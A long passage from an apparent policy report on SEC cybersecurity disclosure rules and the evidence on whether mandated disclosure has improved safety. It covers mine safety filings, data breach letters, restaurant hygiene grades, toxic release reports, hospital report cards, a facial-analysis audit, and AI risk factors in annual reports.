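Only the U.S. Attorney General can authorize a delay, on the ground that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it. AT&T used this exception after learning on April 19, 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records, which turned out to cover nearly all its mobile customers. It filed its report on July 12, 84 days later, after the Justice Department twice approved a delay.

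The annual duty comes from Item 106 of Regulation S-K, and companies publish their answers under Item 1C of the annual report. A company must describe any processes it has for finding and managing material cyber risks, how the board oversees those risks, and what part managers play. It must also say whether cyber threats, including earlier incidents, have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to. Item 106 does not require a count of incidents or any test results.

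The rule deals awkwardly with small incidents that add up. The SEC dropped a proposal that companies assess whether immaterial incidents are material when combined, and instead added "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" to its definition of an incident. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five trade associations for banks and securities firms object that a company cannot tell whether a series means several attacks by one hacker, similar attacks by different hackers, or any similar incidents over a year or more. An AI agent that makes the same small payment error for thousands of customers would raise the same question about which errors to group together.

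### What companies wrote in the first year

The best evidence on the annual disclosure duty comes from Haapamäki and Sihvonen's *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026). They collected the Item 1C sections that companies filed in 2024, the first year of the requirement. Their sample included 3,440 companies after they removed funds, shell companies and companies with missing or very small accounts.

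They measured each section's length, redundancy and specificity. The average length was 739 words. To measure redundancy, they had a language model summarize each section and calculated how much shorter the summary was. The summaries were 59% shorter on average, which would cut a typical section to about 300 words. These sections had less padding than the part of the annual report where managers discuss results, which an earlier study had found shrank by 79%. For specificity, they used the measure that Hope and colleagues had applied to risk factors. A typical section had about 37 names, dates, amounts and similar details, equal to 5% of its word count.

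Companies could have met the new requirement by moving old text under a new heading. To check whether they had, the researchers trained software to sort sentences about cyber risk by topic and compared the new sections with the risk factors in the same annual reports.

| Topic | Share of cyber sentences in risk factors, 2024 | Share in Item 1C, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Material risks | 76% | 13% |
| Processes for managing risk | 16% | 43% |
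| Board oversight | 1% | 20% |
| Managers' role | 1% | 13% |
| Other topics | 6% | 11% |

The new sections added to what companies already disclosed. The median company wrote 29 sentences in Item 1C and kept the cyber risk discussion in its risk factors about the same length, at 26 sentences compared with 25 a year earlier. The fixed questions thus led companies to disclose information they had rarely volunteered, mainly about who is responsible for what.

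But readers can learn little from the answers about how a company has fared. About 16% of the companies had previously disclosed a cyberattack. After adjusting for size, industry and other characteristics, Haapamäki and Sihvonen found that these companies' sections were not longer, more specific or more redundant than the rest. The same was true of companies that had reported weak controls over their IT systems. Before the rule, a past breach had been one of the best predictors of how much a company wrote about cyber risk.

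The researchers offer two explanations for this change. First, Item 1C covers governance, which companies had hardly discussed in their risk factors, so their earlier writing about cyber risk is a poor guide to what they write there. Second, the rule requires every company to describe its processes, so a breached company no longer stands out by doing so. Both explanations depend on what the rule requires companies to describe. A company with three past breaches and a company with none can both truthfully write that the head of security briefs the audit committee every quarter.

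Other characteristics did predict what companies wrote. The largest companies wrote about 900 words and the smallest about 500, and the large companies' sections were more specific and more padded. Companies tended to write long or specific sections when their close competitors did. Even so, the models explained only 16–18% of the differences between companies, so managers evidently kept considerable freedom under a rule meant to standardize their answers.

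Companies whose annual reports contained more legal language, which the researchers treat as a sign of exposure to lawsuits, wrote shorter and less specific cybersecurity sections. With risk factors, fear of lawsuits seems to encourage longer text. A plausible explanation is that warnings about risks protect a company in court, while a description of its own controls gives shareholders a statement to check against the facts, so the company has reason to keep that description brief.

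### Investors and analysts barely reacted

To test whether investors used the new sections, Haapamäki and Sihvonen looked at share prices and trading in the three days around each filing. They excluded companies that announced earnings in those days, since investors would have been reacting to the earnings, and companies with very cheap shares, whose prices are volatile. That left 1,204 filings. A section's length, redundancy and specificity were each unrelated to how far the price moved and how heavily the shares traded. This was also true for companies with past incidents and for those in industries with high cyber risk.

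Every company in this test had to publish an Item 1C section, so the researchers could compare longer sections with shorter ones and precise sections with vague ones, but could not compare companies that had a section with companies that did not. The test therefore would not show whether investors learned a little from every section equally.

Analysts did not show much interest either. The researchers studied 345 companies that had discussed cybersecurity in at least one analyst call, and measured how prominent the subject was in the question sessions before and after the rule took effect. American companies showed no statistically significant increase compared with foreign companies outside the rule.

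Their last test looked at 11 companies that had to amend their annual reports because they forgot the section. Downloads of these amendments could show how much interest there was in the cyber disclosure itself. Relative to the original reports, the amendments drew somewhat more downloads than 749 amendments on other subjects, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With only 11 cases, the test could also have missed a substantial effect.

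Haapamäki and Sihvonen give two possible explanations for this lack of reaction. The first is that investors regard the sections as boilerplate. Four industry experts they interviewed leaned towards this view, saying that the texts were written for compliance and were vague because companies feared lawsuits and helping hackers. The second is that the annual section confirms what investors have already learned from faster sources, above all the 8-K notices. Such confirmation does not move prices, but managers may be more honest during the year because they know it is coming.

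The second reading is plausible for a company that has just reported an attack. But only 32 of the 1,204 companies in the price test had filed an Item 1.05 report in the previous 12 months, so the other 1,172 had no such report to confirm. For most companies, the boilerplate explanation fits at least as well as the possibility that investors took the absence of a notice as good news. The researchers say that they cannot rule out the boilerplate explanation, and that one year of data is too little for firm conclusions.

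### What the incident notices revealed

Investors do react to news of an actual breach. Spanos and Angelis (2016), as summarized by Haapamäki and Sihvonen, reviewed 45 studies of share prices and found a significant fall in about three quarters of cases. Gordon and colleagues (2024) compared breaches that companies announced on Form 8-K with breaches that became public in other ways, such as through the press or a later annual report. They found that prices fell more sharply after an 8-K and then recovered more strongly.

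That comparison cannot show that the 8-K itself caused the fall, because companies presumably choose that form for their worst breaches. But a dated event with a known victim changes what investors think a company is worth, while 739 words about its committees in an annual section apparently do not.

The new Item 1.05 reports were hard to interpret at first. Some companies filed before deciding whether the incident was material, and some, including AT&T, filed while saying they expected no material impact. SEC staff wrote to most of the companies that filed in the first seven months, according to SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), and many of the letters showed that the company and the staff understood the rule differently.

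Companies had reason to file early. If a company waits and the incident proves serious, the SEC may accuse it of unreasonable delay, while the risks of filing too soon are less obvious. But an Item 1.05 report is useful to investors mainly because it shows that the company considers the incident material. If companies file whenever they are nervous, investors can no longer infer this from a filing, much as cybersecurity risk factors became uninformative once every company included one.

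In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, said that companies should use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. He encouraged them to report immaterial incidents, and those they were still assessing, under Item 8.01, the same form's voluntary section for other events. A company that later decides such an incident is material must still file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that decision.

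Companies followed this advice. By SIFMA's count they have since filed about 50 cyber notices under Item 8.01, and the number of Item 1.05 reports fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025. These figures only weakly support the trade groups' conclusion that companies can manage without Item 1.05. Gerding's advice would produce such a fall if most early filings had concerned immaterial incidents, but so would companies starting to use Item 8.01 for incidents they ought to call material. Someone outside the company would have to judge the incidents to tell which explanation is right.

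### The attacks that companies withheld

Notices cover only what companies choose or feel bound to reveal. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies had disclosed themselves with attacks that companies had kept quiet about and outsiders later exposed. In the month when the news came out, share values fell by about 0.7% for the disclosed attacks and 3.6% for the withheld ones.

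The researchers concluded that managers had tended to withhold the more severe attacks. Part of the larger fall may instead reflect investors' worry about what else the managers have hidden. The sample also leaves out attacks that nobody exposed, which could be milder or better hidden. The study is still the best argument for a duty to report, because it describes what companies did when they had only general disclosure rules and SEC guidance to follow. It cannot show whether the 2023 rule changed their behaviour, since all these attacks came before it.

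### Enforcement and the SolarWinds cases

The SEC's best-known cyber cases also concern events before the rule. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds, and had used it to enter customers' systems. The US government attributed the attack to Russian intelligence.

In October 2024, four technology companies settled SEC charges that they had played down the hackers' intrusions into their systems. They paid about $7 million in total, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

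| Company | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | It mentioned access to a limited number of emails but not to at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It described intrusions and their risks in generic terms |
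| Mimecast | $990,000 | It left out what kind of code the hackers took and how many encrypted passwords they reached |

The Unisys case shows that the SEC will sometimes punish a company for saying that something "could" happen when it already has. But the penalties were small, and two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected to the cases. They wrote that the SEC should treat companies under attack as "victims of a crime, rather than perpetrators of one". SIFMA quotes this line in its argument for repeal.

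The case against SolarWinds itself went worse for the SEC. In October 2023 it sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's weak security before the attack and about the attack's seriousness afterwards. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the claims, including those about the company's risk factors and the 8-K it filed after discovering the attack. The judge let one main fraud claim proceed, over a statement on SolarWinds' website that described strong passwords and strict access limits. The SEC said the company's internal messages contradicted that statement. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the case for good, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

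The outcome fits the pattern in the first-year filings. The SEC's challenge to SolarWinds' general warnings failed, while its challenge to the company's specific claims about its own controls continued for another 16 months. A cautious lawyer would conclude that a company should say less about its controls. The SEC brought all these cases under older rules on misleading statements and internal controls, so none of them settled how long a company may take to decide that an incident is material.

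### The campaign for repeal

In November 2023, the month before the reporting duty began, the ransomware group AlphV tried to use the rule against one of its victims. It complained to the SEC that the financial software company MeridianLink had not reported the attack. Even if the rule had been in effect, the four-day deadline would have started when MeridianLink decided the attack was material, not when the attack happened.

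The five trade associations cite this episode in their May 2025 petition asking the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, and say that hackers have used the rule this way several times. A threat to inform the SEC works best against a company trying to keep a material attack quiet, and has much less force against one that has already filed. But a company that honestly considers an attack immaterial may still fear an investigation, so the threat can add some pressure even if the company has done nothing wrong.

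The associations object mainly to the timing. They say a company may have to publish while hackers are still inside its systems, which alerts them, attracts others and pulls staff away from repairs. The objection is strongest when an attack is obviously material from the start, such as one that stops a factory, because the company then has to file within days even if repairs are unfinished. Its early statements may turn out to be wrong, and shareholders can sue over them. According to SIFMA, insurers may also use them to refuse a claim.

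A company can postpone the report only under the national-security exception. To use it, the company must promptly contact the FBI or another agency and explain the attack in detail, often before understanding it. The Justice Department must then decide within the four days. The groups point out that most state data-breach notification laws give the police more freedom to ask for a delay.

Some critics of public disclosure want companies to report to the government in confidence instead. Banks already face at least ten federal requirements of this kind, and Congress created a much broader one in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Companies in critical sectors such as energy will have to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The government can share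 the reports among its agencies but can publish them only in anonymized form. Companies have less to fear from a confidential report, so they can be more candid, and CISA can warn other possible victims before the hackers know that anyone has noticed them.

That is a good argument for confidential reporting, but it does not show that public reporting is unnecessary. The SEC considered CIRCIA when it adopted the rule and noted that investors would never see the reports. Many listed companies are also outside the critical sectors and have no equivalent of a bank supervisor to report to. CIRCIA's duties begin only once CISA finishes its rule, which the groups still described as forthcoming in April 2026. SIFMA's *Financial Trades Urge CISA to Rescind and Revise Overly Broad Cyber Reporting Rule* (2025) records that four of the five had asked the agency to withdraw its draft and start again.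 The four objected that the draft was broader than Congress intended and took staff away from defending banks and their customers.

In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that policymakers should tie each reporting duty to a public purpose. This would clear up much of the dispute, because a shareholder deciding whether to sell and an agency trying to stop the next attack need different facts at different times.

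In April 2026 the associations widened their demand to include Item 106. They told the SEC that companies' annual answers have come to describe committees and procedures in similar ways, partly because companies copy one another, and that the answers may also show hackers how a company defends itself. These complaints are in tension, since text that would fit most companies can reveal little about any one of them. Still, even a generic section could help someone impersonate the officer in charge of security in an email if it identifies that officer. If the SEC keeps Item 106, the associations want it to cover only incidents that caused actual harm and materially disrupted the business, instead of any that "jeopardizes" a system. This change would exclude near misses.

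Supporters of the rule, such as California's public employee pension fund, CalPERS, told the SEC that voluntary disclosures were too scattered to use. The associations reply that without Item 1.05 companies would still disclose material incidents under the older rules and the voluntary Item 8.01, but the findings of Amir and colleagues make that hard to accept. Item 8.01 has no deadline and does not specify what a company must disclose, and since *Macquarie* a company that stays silent has little to fear from a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5(b). If the SEC repealed Item 1.05, many companies could wait for their next quarterly or annual report, and some would probably say nothing.

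The rule remains in effect for now. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), Atkins invited comments on the rest of the regulation until April 13, 2026. The changes to Regulation S-K that the SEC proposed in November concern executive and director pay. On December 5, Everything-PR's *Data Breach Disclosure Tracker* (2026) still described Item 1.05 and its four-day deadline as current.

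### Did companies become more secure?

Researchers have so far measured only how much companies wrote in their disclosures, how precise the disclosures were, and whether investors and analysts noticed them. These measures don't show whether the rule prevented attacks. Having to describe its defences could lead a company to improve them, even if its disclosures were short, vague and ignored. Hackers could also break in as often as before despite better disclosures.

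There are some hints that the rule changed what companies do. The experts whom Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed thought its main value was internal, because it made companies document who is responsible for cyber risk and gave boards something to check. Opponents see the same effect as a fault. SIFMA suspects that companies have adopted procedures to suit Item 106 rather than their own needs. Uyeda wants to simplify Item 106 to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices", according to BCLP's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*. The risk consultancy RANE warns that some companies may spend less on security if the SEC relaxes the rules.

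All of these are opinions, and a new committee or procedure does not necessarily stop a hacker. A proper test would compare successful attacks on companies covered by the rule with attacks on similar private companies, before and after 2023. The attack counts would have to come from a source other than the companies' own filings, because the rule changes how many attacks they report. Haapamäki and Sihvonen leave it to later research to determine whether these disclosures affect future attacks.

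## When has mandated disclosure made anything safer?

Researchers have used counts of injuries, illnesses and thefts to test whether several older disclosure rules made people safer. At least one probably did. Others may have improved the published figures but little else, and the most celebrated finding has not held up well.

### Mine safety records that were already public

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Three months later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks, with a section requiring companies that file with the SEC and operate American mines to include their safety records in their annual and quarterly reports. According to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), these records cover health and safety violations, the resulting orders and penalties, related legal actions, and deaths. A company must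 also file a Form 8-K when it receives certain orders from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines. These include imminent danger orders, which signal an especially serious breach. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, companies must report on each mine separately, and small companies are not exempt.

MSHA already published the same records on its website, where anyone could look up how often inspectors had cited a particular mine. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd et al., 2017) therefore tested the effect of disclosing public information a second time. It compared the mines of 151 SEC-registered owners with mines whose owners did not have to file with the SEC.

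After the rule, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries fell by 13% at the registered companies' mines, relative to the other mines. If citations weren't counted per hour, a mine could look safer just because inspectors spent less time there.

The improvement came with a fall in productivity, meaning the amount of coal mined with a given amount of labour. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the business school where most of the researchers worked, puts the fall at 0.9%. That is a modest loss for a 13% fall in injuries, though whether it was worthwhile depends on how bad those injuries were.

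Repetition could have this effect if investors had never looked at MSHA's website. The researchers call SEC filings "the billboards of the financial community", and their evidence on investors fits. When a company reported an imminent danger order on Form 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website. Funds that specialize in socially responsible investing reacted most. Banks, brokers and other financial institutions made about half of all downloads of these notices, and news organizations made about a quarter. Mine managers who expect this audience have a new reason to fix hazards, such as a weak roof, before an inspection.

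Share prices also fell by a median of 1.4 percentage points more when a citation appeared in both places. An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, reported an average fall of only 0.39% when companies disclosed imminent danger orders. The figures measure different things, but the gap between them is a reason to trust the direction of the reaction more than its size.

The filings might also have led campaign groups to put pressure on mine owners. Voh (2023), in *Does mandatory ESG disclosure play a role in NGOs' decisions*, matched 1,125 mines under the rule with 1,125 similar ones and found no significant increase in campaigns against the mines under the rule. This is only one test, from a master's thesis, but it fits the view that the filings worked through investors.

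One weakness of the comparison is that the Upper Big Branch disaster may have put more pressure on other listed owners than on private ones even without the new filings, because the mine belonged to a listed company, Massey Energy. Glaeser and Guay (2017), in *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, asked how far the result applies outside mining. The question is fair because few industries have federal inspectors who visit every site several times a year and publish what they find.

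Hans Christensen, the study's lead author, is wary of using it to justify more such rules. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (2022), he accepted that these rules change what companies do but doubted that the changes last or help society. A listed company can improve its record by selling its most dangerous mine to a private owner, while the same miners keep working there. He presents this as a likely long-term result and gives no figures for how often it has happened. The legal scholar Karen Woody raised a similar objection when the study came out. In *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, she argued that a rule for SEC-registered companies cannot make mining as a whole safe, and that using securities law for this purpose stretches materiality "to a breaking point".

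Christensen also thinks the SEC is the wrong agency. When it asked for comments in 2017 on a similar rule, about minerals that finance war in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 80% of the letters came from individuals, charities, student groups and others who do not usually write to it. Many opposed the war but said little about whether the rule worked. He prefers taxes, penalties or customs checks, which apply to both private and listed companies. These are objections to requiring safety disclosure in securities filings, and they would be much weaker against a law that required every mine owner to report.

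### Letters to the victims of data breaches

Every American state now has a law requiring companies to notify people whose information they have lost in a data breach. A notice may prompt people to freeze their credit or watch their bank accounts, and the embarrassment and expense of notifying many people may persuade a company to protect its data better. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, describes this second effect as making companies bear the true cost of their breaches.

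States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had passed a law with states that had not. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared changes in identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission between the two groups, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

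An early draft put the reduction at only 2%, which Schneier summed up as "not so much". That figure and the later 6.1% may describe nearly the same effect. Breaches caused at most about 35% of the identity thefts whose origin was known. If 350 of every 1,000 thefts began with a breach, a 6.1% cut in those would prevent about 21 thefts, or about 2% of the total.

The true effect could be larger. People who receive a letter may be more likely to notice and report a theft, which would raise the number of reported thefts and hide some of the reduction. A national retailer that has to notify its customers in California may also notify those in Texas, so people in the comparison states get some of the benefit. Still, notification comes only after the data has been taken, so it can do little for someone whose bank details are already on sale.

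An average over all the states also hides large differences between their laws. Some require companies to inform a regulator as well as the victims, some let victims sue, and some excuse the company if it judges harm unlikely. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes newer research by Aniket Kesari that accounts for these differences. Kesari compares each state with a weighted mixture of other states whose earlier theft rates followed a similar path, which is usually fairer than comparing it with a simple average of the rest.

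It is harder to establish whether the laws made companies more careful. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) explains that the laws are supposed to work mainly because companies want to protect their reputation and sales, and concludes that whether they do work is "far from settled". The pressure is weak if customers stay. Patients rarely change hospitals because of a letter about a stolen database, and most people have never heard of the payroll company that lost their records. By contrast, a mutual fund manager who dislikes a mine's safety record can sell the shares the same afternoon.

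### Restaurant grades and the salmonella outbreak

Customers can see a hygiene grade in a restaurant window before they decide whether to eat there. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display a card with the grade from their latest health inspection, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. Each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to make the display compulsory, and most of the large ones did so that year.

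Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that restaurant inspection scores rose by about 5% after Los Angeles County required restaurants to display hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A brought in about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The fall in admissions was the most important result, because scores could also have risen if inspectors had become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business.

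Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, have since introduced restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the 20% figure in 61% of the adoption debates that researchers later identified. New York City set aside $3.2 million for its own grading scheme, raising its food safety budget by roughly 19%.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reproduced the Los Angeles result using the original hospital data from 1995 to 1999. They then extended the data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began. Cases peaked around 1994, and the main cause appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. By 1998 the outbreak was fading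 across the region. That year, the salmonella rate in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, fell by 41%, twice as much as in Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had largely spared. To allow for general changes in hospital use, they also compared foodborne admissions with admissions for digestive disorders unrelated to food. In principle, the calculation takes the change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles and subtracts the change elsewhere, does the same for the other disorders, and then subtracts the second result from the first. Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation but compared Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California. The changes below are in natural logarithms, so –0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

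| Change in hospital admissions after the grades | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness | –0.19 | –0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 | –0.01 |

The estimated effect of the grades is therefore close to zero. The formula that Jin and Leslie used gives –0.28 on the same data, or a fall of about 24%. Outside Los Angeles, foodborne illness fell while other digestive disorders rose, but the formula assumes that they followed one shared trend and averages the two changes to –0.05. Compared with that average, Los Angeles seems to have had an unusual fall in foodborne illness (–0.15) and an unusual rise in other digestive disorders (+0.14), and both gaps add to the estimated benefit of the grades.

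As a further test, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. It showed about the same benefit there, although none of them had changed its policy.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stood by their conclusion. They showed that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of southern California. This may be because restaurants in nearby counties improved too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that adding two earlier years of data is enough to remove the effect. They added that if neighbouring areas influenced each other, this would also undermine the original study, which had treated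 them as independent. The reanalysis is more convincing because, unlike the reply, it accounts for the outbreak.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Customers probably responded to the grades, and restaurants had a reason to seek better ones, but there is no good evidence that fewer people fell ill. Some of the rise in scores may also reflect lenient grading. Ho's earlier paper, *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project, it found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

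Presentation still makes a difference. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco with the review site Yelp. Showing hygiene scores on restaurants' pages reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A warning message on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and those restaurants were then less likely to receive a second warning.

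### When the figures are easier to change than the facts

Unlike restaurants, which do not inspect themselves, factories supply their own data for the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created the inventory in 1986 after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Plants that handle large amounts of listed chemicals must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how many pounds they released into the air, water and ground, and the EPA publishes the figures for every plant. Reported releases fell by more than 40% in roughly the first ten years. Hamilton (1995) found that companies' share prices dropped when the EPA published the first figures, which gave managers a motive to reduce the reported amounts.

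It is hard to know how much of the fall the inventory caused. The plants all began reporting together and had no comparable earlier figures, so there is no natural comparison group, and other environmental laws were becoming stricter at the same time. It is also hard to know how much of the fall was real, because plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the plants' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always appear in those readings. The reports for lead and nitric acid looked particularly unreliable because their digits did not follow the usual pattern for genuine measurements of this kind. Bennear (2008) pointed out that a plant that uses slightly less of a chemical can drop below the reporting threshold, which removes all its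 remaining pollution from the total. She estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

Publishing an accurate figure can also do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, so that patients could choose better hospitals and weak hospitals would improve. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 1% risk of dying each and 10 with a 20% risk each. About three of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the 10 high-risk patients, the death rate falls from about 3% to 1%, even though the surgeon is no better and some of the 10 may die without the operation. The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see dangers that no formula includes.

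Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication. They used records of all such patients, including those who never had surgery, so they could see what happened to anyone surgeons turned away. Bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients, spending on care rose, and the sickest patients did worse. The report cards had some of the intended effect, since patients and hospitals were better matched, but the researchers concluded that the cards did more harm than good over the period studied. They could not say whether hospitals would improve in the longer run.

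### An early test on AI systems

The best-known AI case involved no legal duty. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six countries, named the companies, and showed that each system made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies.

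| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions and improved greatly, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates much like those of the first three before the audit. This suggests that public naming worked quickly. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may also have been improving from a worse start. A company could also tune its system to do well on a well-known set of photographs without making it equally reliable on the street. Nor does a lower error rate in a test show how many people wrong guesses had harmed.

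Unlike in a risk factor section, the companies did not choose the audit's questions or supply the answers. An outside test like this is easiest when anyone can buy access to the system and the right answer to each question is known.

### Do people have to read it?

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that disclosure rules mostly fail because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must pick the useful facts, companies must present them clearly, and ordinary people must notice them, understand them and act on them. If each step worked 70% of the time, all five would work only 17% of the time. Every new rule also competes with the others for attention. One extra page about a loan may be sensible, but the borrower already has 50 pages and is also meant to read about medicines, phone contracts and privacy.

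Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, in *Full Disclosure* (2007), are more hopeful. They think disclosure works when the information fits into a decision people are already making and reaches them in time and in a form they can use. Companies must then notice that people are choosing differently and find it worthwhile to improve. Their model was the grades posted in restaurant windows.

The Los Angeles reanalysis therefore weakens the hopeful account more. The early steps still hold, since diners changed where they spent money, but the reanalysis removes the evidence that anyone's health improved. Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the grades as a rare success but later doubted the 20% figure.

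The mine study is a problem for the pessimists because most of their argument concerns ordinary consumers. No miner or coal customer had to read quarterly reports for injuries to fall. It may have been enough that some fund managers read them and that mine managers knew they would. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2021) provides some broader support. It found that harmful environmental, social and governance incidents became less likely after countries made companies report on these subjects. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of mines within one country, because governments choose when to introduce such rules and may tighten other laws at the same time.

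### Which conditions seem to matter

The table scores each case on five conditions that may explain the results. "Named site" means readers can tell which mine, company, restaurant or product a figure describes. "Comparison" means they can easily compare that figure with the figures for others.

| Case | Countable outcome | Named site | Comparison | Reader with power | Checks on accuracy | Result |
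|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: investors | Yes: federal inspectors | Fewer citations and injuries |
| Breach letters | Partly | Yes | No | Weak: victims | Weak | Slightly less identity theft |
| Restaurant grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: diners | Partly: inspectors vary | Higher scores, no proven fall in illness |
| Toxic releases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: investors and neighbours | Weak: plants report on themselves | Lower reported releases, real fall uncertain |
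| Hospital report cards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: patients and their doctors | Partly: deaths are hard to hide, patient selection is not | Worse outcomes for the sickest |
| Face-analysis audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: customers and the press | Yes: outside testers | Fewer errors at the named companies |

The scores are judgements, and six cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes. The best-supported condition is that someone with power reads the disclosure. In the mine study, the facts stayed the same and only their audience grew, so the change in safety is hard to explain without the larger audience. The San Francisco experiment supports the related point that presentation matters, since Yelp changed how customers saw a score without changing the score.

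The evidence that easy comparison matters is a little weaker. In Los Angeles, restaurant revenue began to depend on hygiene once customers could tell an A from a B, but the grade cards introduced the information and made it easy to compare at the same time, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

The case for accuracy checks rests mostly on inference. Air monitors exposed doubtful reports, which shows that unchecked figures can mislead, but not that checking them would have made the plants cleaner. Countable outcomes and named sites appear in nearly every row, including those for rules with disappointing results, so they cannot explain why some rules worked and others did not. The argument for them is only that readers can do little with a vague statement that names no site. Investors' indifference to companies' descriptions of their cyber governance is consistent with this.

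Hospital report cards met most of the conditions and still hurt the sickest patients, because hospitals could influence which patients were counted. The same could happen with AI agents. A developer that had to publish the share of payments its agent got wrong could halve that figure without fixing the agent, by adding enough small, routine payments to double the total. Just as many suppliers would go unpaid.

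## Do AI risks and incidents reach securities filings?

No American rule specifically requires listed companies to report AI incidents. When a company does tell investors about one, it is usually because managers judged it material under the general duties to describe risks and announce important events. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the rise after 2022. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) measured this by searching over 30,000 annual reports from more than 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning".

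These passages averaged only 2.7 sentences per company in 2024. About 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. Some of these warnings were sensible, since a bank that builds no AI can still lose money to criminals who use it. But cybersecurity warnings spread in much the same way, until every large company had one. The researchers also read 444 sentences on AI risk from 50 companies. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and many sentences were generic or left out what the company was doing about the risk.

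Counts like these cannot show whether a company warned investors about the kind of incident that later occurred. Testing that requires a list of incidents.

### Matching incidents to filings

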